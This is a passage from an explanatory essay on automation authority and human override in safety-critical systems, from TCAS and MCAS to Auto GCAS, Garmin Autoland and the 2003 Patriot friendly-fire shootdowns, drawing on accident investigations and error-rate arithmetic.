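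*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses an FAA summary to compare the Airbus and Boeing philosophies. Airbus wants automation to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope while letting the pilot use all of it. A pilot who has to avoid a mountain can then pull as hard as possible without judging how much the aircraft can take. Boeing's principle is that the pilot has the final authority. No designer can foresee every emergency, and a pilot might reasonably risk bending the wings to avoid hitting the ground. But a confused pilot can push through a soft limit in the wrong direction.

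Hard limits are most dangerous when the sensors are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze during a climb out of Bilbao. The computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and lowered the nose. According to German investigators, the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent, and the crew had to keep pulling back on the stick until they removed the protection by switching off part of the air-data system. Airbus pilots can therefore override a hard limit, but only if they know which equipment to turn off. The protection can also disappear when pilots need it, as it did on Air France 447.

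The safety record does not show which approach is better. Kahn and colleagues point out that the two companies build nearly all large passenger aircraft flown in the West, and that each approach works well when the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

### TCAS and the resolution advisory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft. It sends radio queries to each aircraft's transponder, which replies automatically, and works out how soon the two aircraft might meet. If it detects a possible threat, it issues a traffic advisory, which announces "Traffic, traffic" and shows the pilots where to look. If the threat grows, the more capable version, TCAS II, issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb." The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

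TCAS II selects the maneuver but usually leaves the crew to fly it, which reverses the normal division of work between people and machines. Its designers assume that pilots will begin the maneuver within five seconds of the first resolution advisory, and within about two and a half seconds if the system later strengthens or reverses the advisory. On a few Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the maneuver.

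Pilots can disobey TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and one crew did on July 1, 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, writes that they obeyed within seven seconds. While they were descending, TCAS instructed them to climb. One crew member pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which may have confirmed their decision.

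TCAS had meanwhile ordered the 757's crew to descend, and they did so immediately, so both aircraft were now descending. Twenty-eight seconds after its first order to the Tupolev's crew, TCAS ordered them to climb faster. They kept descending, and eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died, according to the German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

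The aircraft would probably have missed each other if the 757 had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, or if both crews had followed their TCAS instructions. They collided because the 757 crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found the international rules ambiguous about how pilots should respond to an advisory, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

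ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, then made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. This rule saves the seconds a crew would otherwise spend deciding which instruction to follow. Once the crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the conflict is over. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that crews trained in the United States already put TCAS first.

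### Why TCAS stayed silent over Washington

TCAS gives no resolution advisories close to the ground. On the night of January 29, 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. According to Wagner's (2026) presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the airliner's TCAS II gave its crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. Pilots learn not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone, and the airliner was too low for TCAS to issue an instruction to maneuver.

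The collision avoidance system worked as designed. To avoid nuisance alerts, it blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. According to the NTSB's final report, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off had originally set off advisories in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but no one ever adjusted the heights.

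Investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II for airliners. Its traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier, but with its present height limits it would still have given no order to maneuver. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the crew received an order and the risk of a near collision dropped by more than 90 percent. Fitting the helicopter with a version still under development reduced the risk by more than half, even if the airliner kept its old system.

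These figures come from simulations of one encounter, and they don't show how many unnecessary orders a 300-foot limit would produce at busy airports. An unnecessary maneuver just before landing is a hazard. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits and to require them if they prove safe. It found that the probable cause was mainly the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It named the alerting systems' limitations as a contributing factor.

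### The fighter that pulls itself up

A tight turn can drain the blood from a fighter pilot's head, leaving the pilot unconscious and unable to respond to any order. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average loss of consciousness at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A diving jet may hit the ground well before those 27 seconds are over. Other pilots are awake but disoriented, and may believe they are flying level when they are upside down in a dive.

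The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor in another jet shouted "Two, recover." The student had less than four seconds to live when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student or the machine had recovered the aircraft until they watched the recording after the flight.

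By 2022 the US Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the system, reports on its *Auto GCAS* page that the 12 F-16s carried 13 pilots. Some of these saves might be arguable, since people have to judge afterwards whether a pilot would have recovered alone, but the system acts so late that there can't be many such cases. In testing, it completed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

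### The nuisance budget

Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so they would switch off a collision avoidance system that intervened too early and spoiled their attacks. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. The system is therefore not supposed to intervene if it cannot prevent a crash without risking a different accident or getting in the pilot's way.

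The designers had to find out when pilots would stop regarding a takeover as a nuisance. In flight tests, pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier systems had measured the margin in feet above the ground, but these tests measured it in seconds:

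nuisance budget = last moment when a maximum pull-up clears the ground − moment when a takeover stops being a nuisance

Suppose that a pull-up must start no later than 10.0 seconds into a certain dive to clear the ground, and that a takeover before 8.5 seconds would annoy the pilot. The system then has a 1.5-second window in which to start its maneuver.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also liked that it flew a maneuver they knew from training, and that two arrows on the display moved toward each other as a takeover approached. But a pilot might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before.

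It is hard to design a ground collision avoidance system for light aircraft that prevents crashes without activating needlessly. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested one in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented 98.5 percent of the crashes. But records of more than 8,000 real flights showed that it would have activated needlessly on over 30 percent of them, which few pilots would accept. The problem was especially common around airports, where aircraft approach the ground to land.

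Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off or override it. According to an article excerpted by NLR, the test team first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insist on final authority. The team changed its mind after finding that even a slight input in the wrong direction, which a disoriented pilot is quite likely to make, could push the aircraft through the minimum height.

Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 crash in South Korea in which a partial electrical failure disabled both the system and the pilot's main flight displays within 30 seconds, leaving the pilot without the backup or the information needed to fly safely without it.

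The US Navy is adopting similar systems. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the version for older Marine Corps F/A-18s warns the pilot before it acts, and that testers spent 16 of their 64 flights looking for unwanted warnings and pull-ups. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that newer Navy jets will also get one.

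An experimental alternative takes over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on a modified F-16. Their system keeps calculating whether a prepared backup maneuver, such as returning to level flight, could still bring the aircraft to safety without breaking a limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

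When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises as the aircraft nears the point where the backup maneuver would no longer work, and at 1 the backup has full control. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on height, g-force and location, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. The pilot keeps partial control for longer than with a sudden takeover. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, and 14 scenarios are few compared with the 1,670 pull-ups in the Auto GCAS tests.

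### Emergency autoland

Auto GCAS needs control for only a few seconds, because the pilot is expected to recover. Garmin's Autoland is for flights on which no one on board may be able to take back control. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself, for example when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, flies the approach, lands and brings the aircraft to a safe stop on the runway.

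The US regulator first certified Garmin Autoland in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency by October 2026. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland started automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver.

The pilots were conscious throughout. They put on oxygen masks and, according to the operator's statement in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* (2026) reports that they let it continue because of the "complexity" of the situation. They supervised a landing they could probably have flown themselves, so the first use was not quite the case the system was built for.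 Letting the system land may well have been sensible after a sudden loss of pressure.

Autoland's radio message mentioned an incapacitated crew, so people on the ground at first thought the pilots had passed out, according to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian news report. The system could not distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who had chosen not to intervene. One successful landing is encouraging, but it is very little evidence of how often Autoland would fail.

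### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX also acted without waiting for the pilot. The software moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack.

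Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It needed two signals to activate, a steep angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight, because the software read only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

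Boeing accepted this because it expected the pilots to counter any unwanted movement in about four seconds, in line with the FAA's guidance. On that optimistic assumption, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major," a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." Indonesia's accident investigators found that, because of this rating, the design did not have to use both sensors. Using both would have provided a safeguard that did not depend on the pilots' response.

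The stabilizer moved at about 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds, that comes to

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

A crew that took ten seconds to respond would get the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing had evidence that a crew could take that long. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

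The 2.5-degree limit applied separately to each activation, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots had used their trim switches. If the pilots reversed 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would still move a net 1 degree per cycle. After three cycles it would be 3 degrees out of place, more than the 2.5-degree limit.

On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the copilot, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea. The same fault had occurred on the previous day's flight, but that crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A crew had to identify the problem before it could use this remedy.

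Several things made that difficult. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, which Boeing had not included when it tested how pilots responded in the simulator. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Pulling back on the control column stops other unwanted nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS, which Boeing had designed to work while the pilot was pulling. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this broke Boeing's own principle of designing for what pilots already know.

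After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the cutoff switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff. US and French investigators argued that the crew had also contributed to the crash by leaving the engines at high thrust. That criticism is fair, but the crew were also dealing with a false stall warning.

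The Joint Authorities Technical Review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined how MCAS had passed certification. It found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments, through separate groups, so it was hard for anyone there to see how the enlarged version could affect the whole aircraft. It also called for new research on how quickly pilots respond. GAMA (2023), a manufacturers' trade association, lists pilot response time and assumptions about crews among the twelve topics of its recommendations on cockpit design.

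### How the redesign bounded MCAS

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020 with new software and mandatory simulator training.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | One | Two, which must agree to within 5.5 degrees |
| If the sensors disagree | MCAS could still activate | MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
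| Activations | Repeated, as long as the reading stayed high | One each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Total movement | Could add up beyond 2.5 degrees | Never more than pilots can counter with the control column |

The last two changes matter most if the sensor check fails. With the original software, the danger grew with every cycle the pilots failed to stop. The new version moves the stabilizer once and leaves the pilots enough control to climb by pulling back, which they would do instinctively. They therefore no longer need to diagnose the fault within four or even ten seconds.

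The sensor check can detect that one of the two sensors is wrong but not which one, so the software can only switch MCAS off. This is acceptable because pilots can safely fly the 737 MAX without it for the rest of the flight. A system the aircraft could not fly safely without would need at least a third sensor to outvote the faulty one. Even with three sensors, the computers can reject the wrong one. On the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, they rejected the correct sensor because the two frozen ones agreed with each other.

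## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. In both cases the computers had reported an enemy missile that did not exist. The Patriot crews had little time to check the report, and the Army had trained them to trust the system. Pilots can safely fly a 737 MAX after MCAS has switched itself off, but a battery that stops firing leaves the troops around it exposed to attack, so US commanders kept the Patriots working after the first shootdown.

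### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. The television reporter Robert Riggs, who accompanied a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion, describes their work in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The tactical control assistant selects an object with a joystick to start identifying it, and the tactical control officer is responsible for the battery's decision to fire. The battery reports to a battalion command center, where an officer called the tactical director oversees several batteries.

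The radar follows each object as a track, a continuously updated record of its position and movement. The computer classifies the object by comparing its track with stored criteria, such as speed, height and angle of descent, and displays a symbol for its type. One symbol is for ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc to their targets. Another is for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and could destroy the battery's radar.

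The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange with an aircraft's transponder. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but silence is ambiguous because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder replies.

The battery then waits for an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode but proceeds without it in automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley, the Army psychologist, that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to engage, its computers ran most of the battle.

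Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a track is much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode nevertheless gave operators few "decision leverage points," places where they could influence the computer's reasoning while it was working. They could mostly only let it run or stop it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

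In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because semi-automatic mode did not give them enough help in the time available. Crews also had little time in 2003, with roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of Iraqi missile, the FROG-7, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

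Investigators later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed in 1991, and a US Defense Department review, GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, acknowledges that some batteries fired at targets that were not there. But the Army was pleased with the system after the war. According to Hawley, it then relied more on the automatic mode, gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

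Patriot's main job in 2003 was missile defense. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but that a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Friendly aircraft were therefore in danger mainly when a Patriot computer mistook them for missiles.

### False missiles before the war

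Some crews knew before the invasion that a Patriot battery could shoot down a friendly aircraft. False missile tracks appeared on Patriot screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which quotes Riggs. At a camp in Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers following the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

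The battalion's soldiers tried to tell false tracks from real ones, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false ones for practice. Patriot sites in different countries did not warn each other about such anomalies, according to the U.S. Army's internal paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003).

CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reported that the computers usually corrected these mistakes on their own. But the military confirmed that Patriot crews had also had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a battery using simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying together.

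### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The Patriot battery's screen had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The battery had sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply.

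The British inquiry, summarized by the Ministry of Defence, found that several safeguards had failed. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, so a Tornado descending to land could fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

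Mode 1 might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which was too slow for the crew to ask about an approaching missile. According to McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), a data link normally delivers the codes, and without one the crew would have had to get them elsewhere and type them in. The battery could therefore recognize a friendly aircraft only through Mode 4, which depended on a transponder that was not working.

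The other Tornado's IFF was working, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and the Patriot crew might have doubted the symbol if they had known two aircraft were landing together. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an Army Research Laboratory report on the system's human side, says they had less than 10 seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from the wrong classification to the Tornado's destruction, including the missile's flight. These figures may measure different parts of the same event, but they leave it unclear how much checking the crew could have done.

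The sources also disagree on how much of the decision to fire was human. The British inquiry describes a human decision, saying the crew "launched the missile." US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But CBS News describes Patriot as almost completely automatic, with only seconds for an operator to override it, and the Defense Science Board calls the way crews operated it "largely automatic." Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns but does not say what triggered this launch.

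The two official inquiries examined this particular launch, so their account that the crew authorized it is the stronger evidence. But the crew's approval may have made little difference, because they had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The F-16 that fired on a battery

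The next day, March 24, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery by mistake. The battery's radar had locked on to the pilot's Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired an anti-radiation missile. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to a Central Command spokesman quoted by Fox News. CBS News, which dates the incident to March 25, reports that Riggs was traveling with this battery. He and the soldiers thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

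The pilot could tell from a radar lock that something was tracking the aircraft, but not whether it was friendly. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the pilot had done the right thing. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, reports that other allied pilots had to take evasive action and radio for help when Patriot radars locked on to them.

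The incident confirmed to Patriot crews that anti-radiation missiles were a real danger. A battery that waits too long to identify one can lose its radar, and perhaps its crew, so the soldiers who fired at the Tornado had some reason to hurry.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any further launch. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

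On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew one of them, had named Patriot missiles as one of his main worries in his last email home, according to UPI (2003). More than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq every day.

A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion command center also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile as well. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. According to Riggs's sources, the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact at the second battery's position. Intelligence officers had warned of chemical attacks in that area.

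The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby was keeping the launchers from firing. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The safeguard failed because, in automatic mode, the director could not return a launcher to ready, which prepared it to fire, without also authorizing it to fire. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, an operator who received the same order would still have had to decide whether to fire.

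Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference caused the false ballistic missile track. The Patriot missile was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. While searching for a ballistic missile, the seeker found White's aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association, an Army report also named interference as a possible contributor.

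Central Command gave a different account in its summary, saying that operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. It also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but it gave no details. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account of the order to ready the launchers, and Hawley had read documents from the official inquiries. Still, Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, so investigators had to reconstruct the event without that data.

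The crew could have checked the track's speed by opening another page on the display, but the missiles launched before anyone did. A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time. Its screen showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its officers held their fire to examine the flight data, despite orders to launch. The next day, the display at the battery near the front showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. This account comes from Riggs's unnamed sources. If it is right, Patriot crews could recognize false tracks when they had time or a reason for doubt.

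### Why a rare error mattered so much

Patriot batteries made few errors compared with the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in the 30 days the Defense Science Board examined. With two shootdowns, that gives

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 1 error in 20,000 sorties

But US batteries engaged only 11 targets in the whole war, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft:

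2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 percent of engagements

Both figures are correct. The first is closer to what a pilot wants to know before taking off, and the second to what a crew needs to know before it fires. (CBS News counts 12 engagements, three of them with friendly aircraft, because it includes the F-16 incident.)

The figures differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 to 1. If *F* is the number of friendly flights, *e* the chance that a battery wrongly fires at one of them, *M* the number of threatening missiles and *d* the chance that a battery fires at one of those, then

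share of engagements against friends = (*F* × *e*) ÷ (*F* × *e* + *M* × *d*)

In Iraq, *F* × *e* was 2. *M* was 9 and *d* was 1, because Patriots engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area they were assigned to defend. If Iraq had fired more missiles and the batteries had made exactly the same errors, the share would have been much smaller:

| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements against friends |
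|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The same system could therefore look reliable in the massive attack its designers had prepared for and dangerous in Iraq. With only nine missiles, reducing the share to 1 percent would have required an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties, some 22 times lower than the actual rate.

The ratio also affects how much a crew should trust a symbol on the screen. Suppose a missile is 500 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce a certain symbol. With 41,000 friendly flights for every nine missiles, the symbol would still come from a friendly aircraft about nine times out of ten. The false tracks that no aircraft had caused further reduced the odds that a symbol was a real missile.

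These calculations are rough because many flights never came within range of a Patriot, while others passed several batteries. The Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Two errors are also too few to measure a rate precisely, and the true average could easily have been several times higher or lower.

An 18 percent error rate does not prove that crews should have stopped firing. Army commanders said one of the first Iraqi missiles was heading toward an area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A chemical warhead could have killed many of the soldiers. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and it considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in 1991,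 told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown. Doing so would have protected pilots but removed the troops' main defense against ballistic missiles. A better check of each track could have helped protect both pilots and troops, if the crews had had time for it.

### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board task force first discussed identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 of that system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that no one had found the resolve to fix it. The British inquiry concluded that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. If Hawley is right that the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track, a working transponder would have helped it less, because a false track has no transponder to answer a query.

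IFF also has to be extremely reliable before a missing reply is good evidence of a threat. If one friendly flight in 1,000 had a failed transponder, about 41 friendly flights would have given no reply during the war, compared with nine ballistic missiles to engage. In a statement recorded in Hansard (2004), a British minister blamed the broken IFF together with the broad criteria for identifying missiles and rules of engagement that did not protect an aircraft whose IFF had failed.

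The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships shared information much less well than people assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone." Coyle said tests had revealed communications problems with identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the war the Army added satellite radio links to battalion command centers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

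Poor communication explains much of the Tornado loss, but the units involved in the F/A-18 loss were in contact with each other. Their contact made the mistake worse because each new report seemed to confirm the last. If interference or similar software can mislead two radars in the same way, the second radar's report adds much less evidence than its operators may think. A different kind of evidence, such as the flight plan of a Navy jet in the area, would have been more useful than another Patriot track.

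The task force's third criticism was that Patriot's software, displays and operating methods suited heavy missile attacks, in which people might be too slow to handle every target, but did not suit this war. This explanation fits both shootdowns better than IFF problems do. The task force wanted operators to have more control, and the Air Force went further by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. But operators also need enough time and information to use that control, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little of both.

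### Training and the tactical director

Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Their training emphasized what official inquiries called "rote drills" and prepared them poorly for ambiguous situations. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not include this in its training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

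Hawley thinks these problems led to automation bias. That is plausible, although a crew with only seconds to decide might accept the computer's output for lack of any alternative. Training seems not to have been the whole explanation, since the crew to the south presumably had much the same preparation and held its fire. That crew also had more time, and the supposed missile was not heading for its position.

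The Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event ended overestimate how clear the warning signs were. The launch crew probably did not know they had engaged an F/A-18. Navy officials told White's father that everything was probably over within about four seconds after his son saw the missiles. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

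The board's criticism still has some merit. An officer in that position should know which mode the batteries are in, and the finding that soldiers broke launch procedures is a reason not to excuse everyone. But a reprimand would not have corrected the false track or changed the control that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, so he had a stake in this conclusion, but he also faults his own field. Specialists in human performance had assessed Patriot for about 20 years, and he writes that they missed the most important problems, which were the operators' weakening control and need for more expertise.

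Later tests support his view that the causes went beyond the people on duty in 2003. The Army tested new Patriot software, meant to fix many of the wartime problems, with a different unit at the controls. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent." The new unit had also gone into the test without adequate training.

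## Does requiring a human decision prevent mistaken shootdowns?

After the second shootdown of 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this in effect "took Patriot out of the fight," because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can ask for permission and get an answer. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also didn't fire at anything else. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the war didn't show how much damage the rule would have allowed. Similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017.

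Some engagements may already have involved a human decision before the Air Force's rule. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement of a track the system had misidentified. The rule added a second person, further from the radar screen, who might know which friendly aircraft were in the area.

### False engagements and missed missiles

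A crew with an unidentified track on its screen can make two opposite mistakes. It can fire at a friendly aircraft, or it can hold its fire and let a missile through. Suppose *p* is the chance that the track is an enemy missile, *M* is the number of people the missile would kill on average if the crew held its fire, and *F* is the number who would die if the crew fired at a friendly aircraft. Firing then costs fewer lives on average when

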